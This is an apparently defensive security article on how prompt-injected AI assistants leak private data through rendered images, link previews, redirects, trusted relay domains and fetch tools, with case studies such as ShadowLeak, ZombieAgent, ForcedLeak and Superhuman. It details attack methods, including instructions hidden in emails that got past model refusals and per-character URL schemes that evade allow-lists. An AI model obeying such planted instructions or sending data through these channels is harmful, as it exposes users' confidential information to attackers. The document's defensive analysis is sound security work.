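A company can test all of these controls by having the assistant display a picture from a server the company owns and then checking that server's log. The test should use a streamed answer with the picture near the start, and the company should repeat it in each app. Looking at the finished answer is not enough, because SearchLeak's finished answers contained only harmless text.

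### Assistants built from templates

Companies that build their own assistants can't assume that the software includes these controls. In December 2025, *Data Exfiltration via Image Rendering in RAG Chatbot Frontend* showed this with Dify, an open-source platform for building language model applications. The researcher built a retrieval chatbot from Dify's ready-made template and gave it two PDF files, one containing hidden instructions.

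When the user asked about a subject in that file, the search step retrieved the hidden text. The model, GLM-4.6, took the user's name from earlier in the conversation and wrote it into an image's URL. The chat page then requested the image from an outside server. Dify displayed Markdown images and, by default, set no CSP to restrict their sources.

The demonstration was simpler than EchoLeak because there was no filter to bypass and no need to find an approved service. It was a single example with one model, so it gives no success rate. It leaked only a name, but the same route would carry anything else in the context. If Ana's company had built its all-staff assistant from this template, a single PDF in the store could have leaked details from every conversation that touched on the PDF's subject. The researcher recommends a strict CSP or, preferably, turning off Markdown and HTML rendering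 altogether.

### What users lose

Plain text is safest but makes tables and long lists hard to read. Permitting a few elements keeps most of the formatting. Ana would rarely miss outside pictures if they were blocked, but somebody comparing products or planning a journey would lose photographs and maps. The application could fetch such pictures through its own image server, provided that the application chooses the addresses. If the server accepted addresses from the model, it would send the data out just as Teams and Bing did.

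Outside links are harder to give up because people use them to check an answer against its source, but some companies have removed them. Writer.com stopped displaying pictures and clickable links in December 2023, according to PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Writer.com via Indirect Prompt Injection*. Willison reported a month later that Amazon had fixed a leak in its business assistant, Amazon Q, by preventing it from producing any links.

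Google chose to keep links in Gemini. Its sanitiser blocks external images and removes links to known malicious sites, but it doesn't stop links to a site the attacker has just set up. Checkmarx reported the remaining one-click leak on 5 October 2025, and Google closed the report four days later as infeasible to fix. Google also said the problem was not severe enough to track as a security bug.

Google's decision is reasonable for someone asking about public web pages, who has little private data in the context and often needs to follow a link. It is harder to defend for an assistant that reads a mailbox. That assistant could show Ana clickable links to her company's own policy pages, using addresses supplied by the application, and show outside addresses as plain text. To visit an outside site, she would have to copy the address into her browser, a small nuisance a few times a week. She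 could still send her code to a stranger if she copied an address without noticing that it contained the code.

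## Trusted services that pass data on to outsiders

An allow-list controls where a request goes first, but not what the receiving service does with it. A relay is a permitted service that an attacker can use to send data to a destination outside the list, as with Teams in EchoLeak and Bing in SearchLeak. Suppose Ana's company lets her assistant's answers load pictures from only 20 well-known domains, and a stranger's email has made the model put her sign-in code into the address of a picture on one of those domains. Whether the stranger gets the code depends on what that domain lets the public do.

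### Redirects

Many websites have addresses that forward visitors to another site. A check that examines only the first address can approve a request that ends at an untrusted site. ChatGPT's check on links and pictures had this weakness because it always approved addresses on Bing's domain. Tenable's *HackedGPT* (2025) explains that Bing's search results are tracking links, which start on Bing's domain and forward the user to the listed site. Every site in Bing's index, including those set up by attackers, therefore had an approved address.

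Nobody can alter a tracking link, so an attacker couldn't add Ana's code to one. Tenable's researchers got Bing to index a separate page for each letter, then had ChatGPT load the matching links in order to spell out a word. Ten pages, one for each digit, would be enough for a sign-in code. Tenable reported the flaw in December 2024, and *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* (Tenable, 2025) still listed it as unresolved.

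A CSP handles redirects better because the browser checks each new destination against the policy before contacting it. An application that does its own checking has to read each redirect and stop before contacting a site outside the list, because following the redirect to see where it leads would send the request.

### Services that fetch an address, including image proxies

Image search, translation and document conversion services often accept a web address and request it from their own servers. The CSP on Ana's page doesn't affect these requests, because her browser doesn't make them. Five months after fixing SearchLeak, Microsoft patched another image leak through Bing, part of a set of attacks called ReLeak, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

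An image proxy is a fetching service that a company sets up on purpose. When a page requests a picture, the proxy downloads it from the original site and passes it on. This hides Ana's network address from that site and lets the company scan the picture for malware. The CSP then needs only one entry, the proxy, so it looks strict.

But the proxy has to request the picture by its full address, which contains Ana's code. The stranger's log shows the code next to the proxy's network address instead of Ana's. Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a test in which an AI agent posted a picture link to Slack, the workplace chat application. The outside server received several requests, including one from Slack's own image proxy.

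A proxy can refuse any address that lacks a valid signature, a short code that the application calculates from the address with a secret key. For this to work, the application must sign only addresses it chose itself, for example while indexing a document that contains pictures. If the display program signs every picture address in the finished answer, it will also sign any address supplied by an attacker.

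It is safer still to download the pictures during indexing and show Ana the stored copies. The requests then happen before she asks anything, so they can't contain her data. With signed addresses alone, a stranger could send an email containing ten pictures, one for each digit, and have the model reveal digits from her data by choosing which pictures to display.

### Services where outsiders can read what arrives

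Data can also leak through a permitted domain. Superhuman, an email program with an AI assistant, had a CSP that blocked images from unknown sites but allowed the Google Docs domain. That domain also hosts Google Forms, which anyone can use to collect answers from the public and which accepts answers written into a web address.

PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* describes how its researchers used a Google form to collect a victim's emails. They planted instructions in an email, which the victim didn't have to open. When the victim asked for a summary of recent mail, the assistant's answer included an image whose address contained text from other emails. The browser submitted that text to the form when it requested the image, and Google stored it for the researchers to read. A single answer leaked parts of more than 40 emails.

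PromptArmor reported the flaw on a Friday night in December 2025. Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday and deployed its last patches on 11 January 2026, the day before publication. Anyone monitoring the network would have seen only requests to Google, which are routine in most offices.

Rehberger's *Exfiltrating Your ChatGPT Chat History and Memories With Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace The Red, lists what an attacker needs for this kind of leak: a permitted site, a way to send data to it with an ordinary page request, and a way to see what arrived. Microsoft's cloud storage met all three requirements, because ChatGPT's check approved its domain and anyone can rent storage there and read the log of requests. Willison points out that Google's programming tool Antigravity had an even less suitable entry on its default list of permitted sites, a public service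 for recording incoming requests.

### Domains that change hands

Agentforce, Salesforce's AI agent, answers employees' questions from their company's customer records. Many companies have a web form where potential customers leave their details, and Salesforce adds each entry to the customer records. Noma Labs, a security team, found that a leak could start with this form. *ForcedLeak* (Nytro, 2025) is a repost of the team's report.

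The researchers put instructions in the form's description field, which holds 42,000 characters. When an employee asked Agentforce to process that entry, the agent also looked up other potential customers' email addresses and wrote them into an image URL. Salesforce's content security policy allowed the image because the image's domain was on its allowlist. But the domain's registration had lapsed, and Noma had bought it for $5.

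Noma reported the flaw on 28 July 2025 and published it on 25 September. By then Salesforce had recovered the domain and begun blocking unlisted addresses in its agents' output, according to The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025). Carefully reviewing the list when Salesforce first wrote it might not have prevented the flaw, since Salesforce presumably owned the domain then.

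### Chat applications that preview links

After the assistant finishes writing, other programs may process its output and can make their own requests. Chat applications, for example, fetch linked pages to show previews.

In August 2024, an attack on Slack AI, the assistant built into Slack, targeted a password-like key for another service, held in a user's private channel. An attacker in the same organisation posted instructions in a public channel that the user had never joined. When the user asked Slack AI for the key, it found both messages and answered with a link that was labelled as a way to sign in again and had the key in its address. The answer cited only the user's private channel as its source.

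PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* reports that Slack at first called the evidence insufficient and said that all workspace members are meant to be able to search public channels. Slack announced a patch the day after PromptArmor published, according to SC Media's *Slack patches Slack AI issue that could have allowed insider phishing*.

That attack worked only if the user clicked, but a link preview removes this condition. When a message contains a link, the chat application's server visits the page to get its title and a small picture, and the request includes the full address. In February 2026, PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* warned that this exposes people who talk to an assistant through Slack or Telegram. OpenClaw, a popular agent, was vulnerable on Telegram with default settings.

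Slack also previews links by default, including those that apps post. Embrace The Red's *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks* explained in 2024 how developers can turn previews off with two settings on each message, one for links and one for media. Many developers still left them on, as Anthropic did in a connector it published for posting to Slack. Anthropic stopped maintaining the connector in May 2025, but a few weeks later people were still downloading it more than 14,000 times a week.

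Slack's server visits any link in a post to build a preview, no matter who can read the post. An assistant that can post without approval could therefore leak data through a link even if an administrator restricted its Slack connector to a single private channel. For this reason, Rehberger recommends turning previews off by default for any AI that posts to a chat application.

### Mail programs that load pictures

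Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks, asks the user's permission before it sends an email or a Teams message. In May 2026, PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed that Cowork skips this step if the message is to the user. Although the user is entitled to everything in such a message, it can contain externally hosted pictures, which Outlook or Teams requests when the user opens it.

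In the demonstration, the victim had uploaded an 81-line file of working instructions that contained the five planted lines. Copilot obtained download links for the victim's files and put them in the pictures' addresses. Anyone with such a link can download the file without signing in, so one short address can give away Ana's entire salary table. The attack worked in all five trials. It also worked with Claude Opus 4.7, which searched more thoroughly than the default setting and leaked more documents.

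Cowork's sandbox made no difference here because the request came from the user's mail or chat program. Asking for permission might not have helped much either, because the demonstration message looked like the weekly review the victim had asked for, and Cowork's record of its actions never displayed the hidden content. An approval screen would have to show every outside address in the message, and nobody may be there to check it when a task runs on a schedule.

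Administrators can block downloads from chosen SharePoint sites, which prevents Copilot from obtaining download links. PromptArmor notes that people can then view the files only in a browser, and can't print them or open them in Word or Excel. Removing external images from every message the assistant writes would restrict people much less, but only Microsoft can make that change in Cowork.

### Scanners that open links in saved files

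Some storage systems automatically inspect new files and visit the links in them. ReLeak exploited this too, as TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (2026) explains. Copilot saved a document containing a link with private data in its address, and a Microsoft service visited the link even if the victim never opened the file.

The application can remove external references before it saves a file, including clickable links, pictures stored on other sites, remote templates and spreadsheet formulas that load data from the web. Turning a link into plain text may not be enough, since some programs make anything that looks like an address clickable. It is safer to delete any address that the application didn't supply from its own index.

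This is easy for a summary of the parental leave policy, but harder if Ana asks for a list of recruitment agencies with their websites. The application could shorten each link to the agency's home page. That removes the easiest place to hide a code, although an attacker who owns a domain can still receive data in a subdomain, the part of the address before the domain name.

### Auditing an allow-list

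An audit should cover the list that browsers receive, which can be longer than the one administrators see. Salesforce, for instance, adds entries of its own that don't appear on the settings page, according to Salesforce's *Manage Trusted URLs*. The procedure has five steps:

1. Copy the policy from a live page, and collect the separate lists that the link filter, the image proxy and any chat connector use.
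2. Record who needs each entry and why, and delete entries that nobody can explain.
3. Put the five questions below to every entry that remains.
4. Test the answers by sending a harmless marker through each suspicious feature to a server the company owns, then checking that server's log.
5. Repeat the audit on a fixed schedule and whenever a supplier adds a feature.

| Question | What to look for | Example |
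|---|---|---|
| Does it redirect? | Search results, sign-in pages and tracking links that forward visitors | Bing's links in ChatGPT |
| Does it fetch? | Any feature that accepts a web address | Bing's image search in SearchLeak |
| Does it store data for outsiders? | Forms, comments, file storage and visitor statistics | Google Forms in Superhuman |
| Does it serve several customers? | Whether a stranger can open an account under the same domain | Microsoft's cloud storage in ChatGPT |
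| Could it change owner? | Registration dates, and old subdomains that point to closed accounts | The lapsed domain in ForcedLeak |

At the time of ForcedLeak, Salesforce's list of allowed domains had 22 entries, 15 of which covered every site under a domain. One allowed all of Amazon's cloud domain, where anyone can rent storage and read its access logs. Another allowed all of Cloudinary, an image host that can fetch pictures from other sites for its customers. So Noma probably didn't need the lapsed domain, and renewing its registration would not have been enough. Willison reports that Salesforce audited and corrected the whole policy.

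Internal services belong in the audit too. ChatGPT runs code in isolated containers, which could not contact each other but could all use one internal store of software packages. Researchers at Check Point found that one account's container could leave text in the store for another account's container to read, and used this to move a victim's Gmail data to an attacker's session. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* reports that OpenAI has fixed the flaw. An assistant that can't run code couldn't have used the store in the same way, but any shared cache or file store it can write to might also let data pass between accounts.

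### Exact addresses instead of whole domains

A CSP entry can be narrowed to expose fewer features by including a path, the part of an address after the domain. If Superhuman had allowed only the path for Google documents, the browser would have blocked requests to Google Forms.

When a browser checks an address against a path rule in a Content Security Policy (CSP), it ignores everything after the question mark, where addresses usually carry data. After a redirect, it also ignores the path, though it still checks the domain. A path rule can therefore keep Ana's code away from a form, but it can't stop the code from being sent in the part of an address after the question mark.

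An application's own link filter can compare the whole address instead of only the domain. Glean, which sells a workplace search assistant, offers both methods (*Untrusted URL monitoring*). If an administrator chooses full matching, the filter trusts a link that a search returned but not the same link with extra data at the end. Domain matching would let the altered link through.

Glean's filter also has built-in exceptions that customers can't remove in the settings. They include a Microsoft interface that serves every Microsoft 365 customer and any domain the user has mentioned in a message. For example, if a user pastes a link to an online form, the filter will accept other addresses on the same domain. Customers should audit these exceptions along with their own entries.

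OpenAI has moved away from lists of trusted domains for pages and pictures that ChatGPT loads automatically. *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (OpenAI, 2026) cites redirects and the frequent warnings that strict lists produce, which people learn to click through. OpenAI now checks whether a crawler with no access to users' conversations has already found the exact address on the public web. This avoids maintaining a list by hand, but it requires a web index, and few companies have their own. Embrace The Red adds that even a good check protects only the features whose developers remember to use it.

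### Salesforce's Trusted URLs

Salesforce kept the allow-list and applied it to more of the agent's output. Since September 2025, an administrator has had to approve each outside domain on a page called Trusted URLs. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that Agentforce's chat replaces any other address with a placeholder before displaying the answer. This covers links as well as pictures, so it also stops leaks that depend on the user clicking a link. It does not cover what the agent does through tools, such as sending messages.

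Agentforce Coworker's protection depends on which URLs administrators add to its trusted list. Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* tells them to add their outside data sources. Its example is the whole Google Docs domain, the same entry that failed at Superhuman. According to an older version of Salesforce's manual, new entries allow images by default. An administrator who followed the example and left that option on could reopen the same route for leaks. PromptArmor advises turning images off unless the agent needs them, and avoiding wildcard entries for sites that host other people's content.

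Administrators also have a reason to approve too much, because people complain when an unlisted link stops working, while an overly broad entry causes no visible trouble. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* (2025) notes that each entry applies to the company's whole Salesforce system, so a domain that one web page needs also becomes available to the agents.

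### Keeping the list short

Asking five questions about each of 22 domains means finding 110 answers and keeping them up to date. Some answers depend on features that a supplier can add without telling anyone. A large company might manage this, but Ana's employer probably won't. An audit that stops after the first year would miss the next domain to lapse.

Several of the other controls need little upkeep. Developers can turn off previews once for each connector and remove outside pictures from messages in one place, though they should retest both after updates. They can also restrict the application to loading pictures from a store that the company controls, which removes every outside domain from the list of allowed picture sources.

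Outside links still take work to manage. Ana needs one only a few times a week, but a colleague in sales who checks customers' websites all day would need either a long list of approved sites that somebody maintains or permission for each unlisted site.

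## Limiting the web addresses the assistant can request

Removing outside links and pictures from answers doesn't stop leaks from an assistant that can open web pages itself. If a stranger's email makes the model add Ana's sign-in code to a web address and open it with its fetch tool, the code ends up in that site's log, just as it would if a picture were loaded from that address.

The assistant's provider usually runs the fetch tool on its own servers, so the request doesn't come from Ana's browser. A Content Security Policy has no effect on it because the policy only instructs browsers. The request doesn't pass through her employer's network filters either, and the tool may send the code before the first word of the answer appears on her screen.

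Google's Gemini had this gap in 2025. Tenable's *The Trifecta* reports that Google had restricted what Gemini's answers could display, for example by sending links through a Google address, so the researchers looked for a way to leak data through Gemini's tools. Tenable's *Gemini Browsing Tool* reports that the browsing tool would send a user's saved information and location to an outside server, because the protections against leaks through pictures and links did not cover the tool. Google has since blocked this.

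### ShadowLeak

ChatGPT's Deep Research mode spends 5 to 30 minutes reading web pages, and the user's mailbox if connected, before it writes a report. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes how a single email could make it leak private data. In Radware's test, the user asked for research on the day's emails about a new employee. The agent read a genuine personnel email containing an employee's name and home address, then read the attacker's email, which contained hidden instructions to put those details into a web address. The agent opened that address from OpenAI's servers, without the user clicking on anything or seeing anything unusual.

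Radware needed several attempts to get this far. The model refused plain requests to send personal data. Better disguised instructions got past this refusal, but the model often treated the address as suspicious and searched for it online instead of opening it. When it did open the address, it would not include readable personal details. It did include them in encoded form, and from then on the attack worked every time in repeated tests.

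These obstacles all depended on how suspicious the request looked, and nothing reliably limited where it could go. ChatGPT already checked the addresses of pictures before displaying them, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages the agent could open. OpenAI received the report in June 2025 and fixed the flaw in early August. Radware, which was developing a product to protect agents, recommends monitoring an agent's behaviour for departures from the user's goal. A limit on addresses would have stopped this attack without anyone having to judge whether the agent had departed from that goal.

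### Instructions to the model and limits on the network

*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of defence. The team, from eBay, built an assistant on qwen2.5:7b, a small open model, and placed a secret key in its context. They then asked it to summarise a web page with planted instructions to send the key to another server. The instructions were in the page's title, description, body or link text. The assistant reached the page directly or through redirects, and had to send the key whole or in four pieces. The team ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

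The assistant contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88%) and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95% of the successful attacks, the summary contained nothing wrong, so a filter on the answer would have missed them.

The team tested defences on one of the simplest versions of the attack, again with 30 runs each.

| Defence | Runs in which a request reached the attacker |
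|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Tags marking web text as untrusted | 100% |
| An instruction never to obey web pages | 66.7% |
| Tags and instruction together | 56.7% |
| A list of permitted domains | 0% |
| A block on suspicious-looking addresses | 0% |
| A filter for words such as "password" | 0% |
| A filter for random-looking text | 0% |

The gap between 66.7% and 56.7% is only three runs, so the tags may have added nothing. The list of permitted domains was certain to work because the attacker's domain wasn't on it, but that certainty is also what makes such a list attractive. The model tried to send the key in all 30 runs, and the list blocked every attempt.

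The other three zeros are less convincing. The block on suspicious addresses looked for words such as "collect", which attackers can easily avoid. Without a defence, the model tried to leak the key in every run. It tried in only 23.3% of runs with the word filter and in none with the randomness filter, but a filter that inspects finished requests shouldn't change how often the model makes them. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes disguised the key, but then some disguised keys should have got past the word filter.

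Neither text filter would protect Ana's six-digit code. The code contains no suspicious words. The randomness filter flags only strings that are longer than ten characters and have more than 4 bits of entropy per character. Her code is too short, and its entropy is at most log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits per character.

The experiment favoured the attacker because the model was small, had minimal instructions, and didn't have to search for the secret. A 2026 model would probably follow far fewer of the planted instructions, so the 88% figure matters less than the difference between relying on instructions to the model and limiting what it can reach.

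Splitting the key into four pieces made each request look more innocent but the attack less reliable. At least one request reached the attacker in 77% of these runs, compared with 99% when the key was sent whole. The attacker probably got the complete key less often than that, because a run counted even if only one piece arrived. The paper's more detailed measurements don't show how often, because they contradict each other. They put sensitive text within the first request in 26.3% of split runs but within the first three requests in only 15.8%, and under the paper's own definition the second figure can't be lower than the first.

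### ZombieAgent

After ShadowLeak, OpenAI restricted ChatGPT to opening links exactly as it received them, so it could no longer add private data to the end of a web address. Radware's *ZombieAgent*, published in January 2026, describes how the researchers got around this restriction by splitting the data into single characters.

The attacker's email supplied a ready-made address for each letter and digit. To send a 7, ChatGPT opened the address that stood for 7. Numbered versions of each address preserved the order of the characters. ChatGPT followed the rule, since it never changed an address, but the attacker could work out the data by seeing which addresses it opened. Rehberger's 2023 test of ChatGPT's picture check had pointed to the same weakness.

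A rule about memory also failed. OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from using its memory after using connected services such as Gmail in the same conversation, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and connected services afterward. Radware put instructions in a file, and when the user shared the file, ChatGPT saved them to memory. In later conversations, ChatGPT read its memory, followed the saved instructions to open the attacker's email, and leaked data before answering the user. OpenAI had also barred ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses stored in memory, but here the addresses came from the email.

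Radware reported the flaws on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. According to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack as a vicious cycle in AI continues*, ChatGPT now opens a link from an email only if the address is in a public index or the user supplied it.

### How much a choice of addresses can carry

If the model can choose among k addresses, each request can leak up to log₂ k bits. With 36 addresses, one for each letter and digit, the limit is about 5.17 bits. Ana's six-digit code holds 19.93 bits, so leaking it takes four requests (19.93 / 5.17 ≈ 3.9).

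The exact number depends on what the attacker's server can observe.

| Conditions | Different messages the attacker can distinguish | Requests needed |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses may repeat, order visible | 36⁴ = 1,679,616 | 4 |
| No address may repeat, order visible | 36 × 35 × 34 × 33 = 1,413,720 | 4 |
| No address may repeat, order hidden | 1,947,792 ways to choose 6 of 36 | Up to 6 |

In the last case, choosing five addresses gives only 376,992 combinations, too few for a million codes. Some codes could use fewer than six addresses, so six is the maximum.

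To reach these minimums, the model has to convert the code into a sequence of addresses, and it might make mistakes. ZombieAgent's method, which uses one address per character, needs no arithmetic and would take six requests.

Embrace The Red suggests preventing an agent from opening the same address twice in a session, or keeping a saved copy of each page for a few minutes so that a repeated request never reaches the site. Either would disrupt the simplest version of the attack, which uses one address for each digit. If Ana's code were 771204, the attacker would see only one 7. But an attacker could instead use 60 addresses, one for each digit in each of the six positions. The agent would then never need to repeat a request, and the requests could arrive in any order.

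A cache shared by all users should give more protection. Once one victim's assistant has opened an address, later requests for it won't reach the attacker until the saved copy expires, so the attacker has to keep supplying new addresses. This is easy if the attacker can email them, and harder if each one must first get into a search index.

Limiting the number of requests protects short secrets poorly. If each request can go to any of 36 addresses, three requests can convey 46,656 different messages, which is enough to narrow a million possible sign-in codes to about 21. If the sign-in page allows five guesses, an attacker then gets in nearly a quarter of the time. With 1,000 addresses, two requests can reveal the whole code.

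Limiting the number of requests per question protects Ana's salary table much better. If each request leaks one character and the limit is ten, copying 3,000 characters takes 300 questions. But a limit of ten would severely hamper research assistants, since those that Jeong and colleagues studied visited 70 to 140 domains per question.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973), Butler Lampson asked how a customer could run somebody else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. Even if the program can't send messages, it could encode data in the bill its owner receives for its use. A page request can leak data in a similar way, because the site must receive the request for the tool to work, and the choice of page can carry a message. Lampson proposed, in part, that the customer rather than the program should determine what such channels carry. For Ana's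 assistant, that would mean fixing the addresses before the model reads anything private, or sending no requests at all.

### Permitted domains

The simplest rule is to let the fetch tool contact only listed domains. This guarantees that each request first goes to a listed domain, but the model can still write any address within that domain, so a single request can carry hundreds of characters of private data. The list is therefore safe only if no listed site redirects requests to outsiders, relays data to them or stores data where they can read it.

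A fixed list of allowed sites works well if it contains two or three sites that the company runs. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) objects that such a list severely limits assistants whose value comes from broad outside knowledge. That is a serious problem for a market researcher, but Ana mostly needs official guidance on employment law, which a few government sites would cover.

The tool also has to compare domains correctly. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-24052* describes a flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, whose fetch tool checked only whether an address began with a trusted name. Anyone can register a domain and put a trusted name in front of it, because the end of a domain name determines who owns it. Anthropic fixed this in version 1.0.111. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, its guide for developers, also warns that attackers can use letters from other alphabets that look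 identical to Latin ones. In the tool this guide covers, allowing a domain also allows all its subdomains.

### Addresses the user typed or a search returned

Anthropic's fetch tool has a separate rule that applies even without a list of domains. Claude can open only addresses that are already in the conversation, for example because the user typed them or a web search returned them, and not addresses it constructs itself. Software outside the model enforces the rule, so instructions in an email can't override it. The rule would have blocked ShadowLeak's final address because the model constructed it.

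The guarantee depends on what counts as coming from the user. Willison pointed out in September 2025 that many applications paste untrusted text into the same message as the user's question, and the tool then treats any link in that text as the user's own. According to Anthropic, links also qualify if they come from tools that the developer's application runs. If Ana's company connected her mailbox in either way, a stranger could email her a set of ready-made web addresses and the tool would accept every one. ZombieAgent's method should then work. The company can prevent this by removing web addresses from retrieved emails before the model reads them.

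Until July 2026, the tool also accepted links found on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul exploited this with a website for a fictitious coffee shop. When Claude visited, the site claimed it had to verify the user and offered a link for each letter of the alphabet. The page behind each link offered another set, so Claude could spell out a word by moving from page to page. Willison reports that Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer this way. The site showed the trap only to Claude's fetch tool, so a person checking the page would have seen nothing wrong.

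The tool treated a link as safe if Claude hadn't written it, but the attacker had written these links. Nested pages also removed the practical difficulties in ZombieAgent, because the attacker's server could generate new links at each step. It didn't need a long list in advance, no address had to repeat, and the order of the requests was always clear.

dyb, in *The Read-Only Lie*, notes that the tool could only read pages, not submit anything, and that this made no difference. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally, and it closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links from the pages it fetches. Tencent's *Why AI Agent’s Memory Becomes Attacker’s Data Goldmine* (2026) describes a similar alphabet of links that worked on an experimental agent. That agent's own instructions told it to do whatever web pages asked, so the test says little about how easily other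 agents would fall for it.

The fix also blocks some useful links. If Ana asks about a government page that links to a form, the assistant can read the page but can't open the form unless a search also finds it or she pastes in its address.

A narrower route probably remains through search results. An attacker could get 36 pages indexed by the search engine, one for each letter and digit, each containing a distinctive phrase. The attacker could then leak data one character at a time by having the model search for the matching phrase and open the result. This takes two steps per character and fails if the search engine doesn't index the pages. Anthropic acknowledges that some risk remains and suggests switching the tool off, limiting its domains or capping the number of requests if data theft is a concern. Its documentation gives no default cap.

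### Addresses a crawler has already seen

Under OpenAI's January 2026 rule, ChatGPT automatically opens only addresses that a separate crawler has already found on the public web. An address with Ana's code added to it would be among them only by coincidence. If the crawler hasn't found an address, ChatGPT looks for another source or shows the user a warning.

OpenAI's rule is more useful for research than Anthropic's because the assistant can follow links from page to page as long as the pages are public. It blocks pages too new for the crawler to have found and private links the crawler will never find. OpenAI guarantees only that the agent should not quietly leak user data through the address itself. It does not promise that a page is trustworthy or free of hostile instructions.

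The assistant's choice of which address to request can reveal private information even if the address itself may contain none. According to Embrace The Red, OpenAI acknowledges this in its paper on the rule, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Anyone with a reasonably large blog probably has 36 indexed pages and could assign one to each letter and digit. Rehberger adds that an attacker could use thousands of pages.

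A large set of pages seems easier to exploit under this rule than under Anthropic's, because the address only has to match the index. If the pages' names follow a pattern, the email could describe the pattern instead of listing every address. A site with 1,000 numbered pages in the index could then receive Ana's code in two requests. OpenAI could make this harder by watching for several visits to one obscure site in a conversation, though two visits would be hard to distinguish from ordinary reading.

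Rehberger also believes that once a user types an address, ChatGPT trusts it for the rest of that chat. This is sensible, as long as the application doesn't treat pasted or retrieved text as typed.

### Stored copies only

Lockdown Mode keeps an attacker from seeing which pages the model chooses, because ChatGPT reads them from a stored collection instead of requesting them from the site. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that no live browsing requests leave OpenAI's network. The attacker's log stays empty whether the model can choose among 36 pages or a million. OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began offering it to personal accounts in June.

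An ordinary cache doesn't give this guarantee. Anthropic's fetch tool, for example, stores pages for speed but still has to contact the site for any page it hasn't stored. A protective cache must return an error for such a page. It should also update its copies on a schedule unrelated to what users read, because otherwise the updates could show a site's owner which pages someone had opened.

With this limit, the assistant may be unable to open some pages and may see outdated versions of others. Ana could still read established guidance on parental leave, but she might not find a change announced that morning. OpenAI allows her to turn the setting off for one chat, but she would lose its protection there. If she needed both her mailbox and the live page, using a separate chat for each would be safer.

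Connected apps need their own limits. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks live access to outside services and changes made through apps when these conflict with its protections. On accounts managed by an organisation, administrators decide which apps remain available. OpenAI advises them not to let an app write anything that an outsider might be able to see. It also says that the mode does not guarantee protection against data leaks, because unforeseen combinations of features may still allow them.

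Willison (2026) welcomes the mode because its fixed restrictions don't rely on an AI system's judgement. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. This is consistent with the capacity calculation, at least for short secrets. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, considers the loss of features worthwhile for people whose position, work or data puts them at higher risk, which would seem to include someone who handles a whole company's personnel records.

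| Rule | What it guarantees | What can still leak through a page request |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted domains | Requests first go only to listed sites | Hundreds of characters per request, if an outsider can read what a listed site receives |
| Typed by the user or returned by a search | The model can't write data into an address | log₂ k bits, where k counts the attacker's pages in search results and any links mistaken for the user's |
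| Already seen by a crawler | No address created for this conversation opens automatically | log₂ k bits, where k counts the attacker's indexed pages |
| Stored copies only | No request reaches the site | Nothing, if the cache never contacts the site on demand |

A developer can combine the rules by allowing only addresses that are already indexed and on a permitted domain. This would exclude the attacker's own site and remove the free text that makes a domain list alone risky.

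### Search queries

None of these address rules restricts the words an assistant sends to a search engine. A query is free text, so the model can put Ana's whole code into one. The query normally goes to the search company, so an attacker who only owns a website can't read it.

However, a tool labeled "search" may be able to request any address, as the web search tool that Rall and colleagues tested could. A tool that uses an outside website's own search box has a similar weakness, because the site's owner sees every query. Developers should therefore check where a search tool sends its text before exempting it from the address rules.

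Even if the search company is trustworthy, a query can disclose a colleague's name and illness to a business that has no need to know them. The application can reduce this risk by writing the query from Ana's question alone, before it retrieves any of her emails. If she asks about the parental leave rules, the query doesn't need anything from her mailbox. But if she asks whether the rules cover a situation that a colleague described in an email, the assistant can't write a good query without reading the email. In that case, Ana could type the general question herself and leave out the colleague's details.

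### Asking the user to approve a request

When an address fails a check, many assistants ask the user what to do. OpenAI warns the user that the link is unverified and may include information from the conversation, and it displays the address. This is better than the typical interface described in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*. Many interfaces shorten addresses or summarise what a tool did, which can hide the part that carries the data. They also tend to ask for permission to use a tool in general, so one approval covers every later request.

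Asking each time could produce 100 questions during a research task that visits 100 sites, and few people would read the last 90 carefully. Lan and colleagues add that users usually can't judge a request presented as a connectivity check or some other technical step.

Showing the full address helps against ShadowLeak, where the address contained a long encoded string, but does little against ZombieAgent, where each address ended in a single harmless character. Ana could have inspected and approved every ZombieAgent address, because no single address contained anything private.

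Ana is better placed to judge the site. The assistant could ask her permission once for each unfamiliar domain, and tell her that it has read her mailbox in this conversation. She might well refuse to let it contact a site she has never heard of, especially if she had only asked about parental leave.

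## Tracking who may see information as it moves through the assistant

Ana could decide more easily whether to approve a request to an unfamiliar site if she knew the request contained nothing private. Filtering the request by its content can't guarantee this, because the model may have disguised the data. Information-flow control instead relies on where the text came from. Software outside the model labels each piece of text with who may read it and how much to trust it. The labels stay with the text when the assistant combines it with other text, and the software checks them before the assistant sends anything out.

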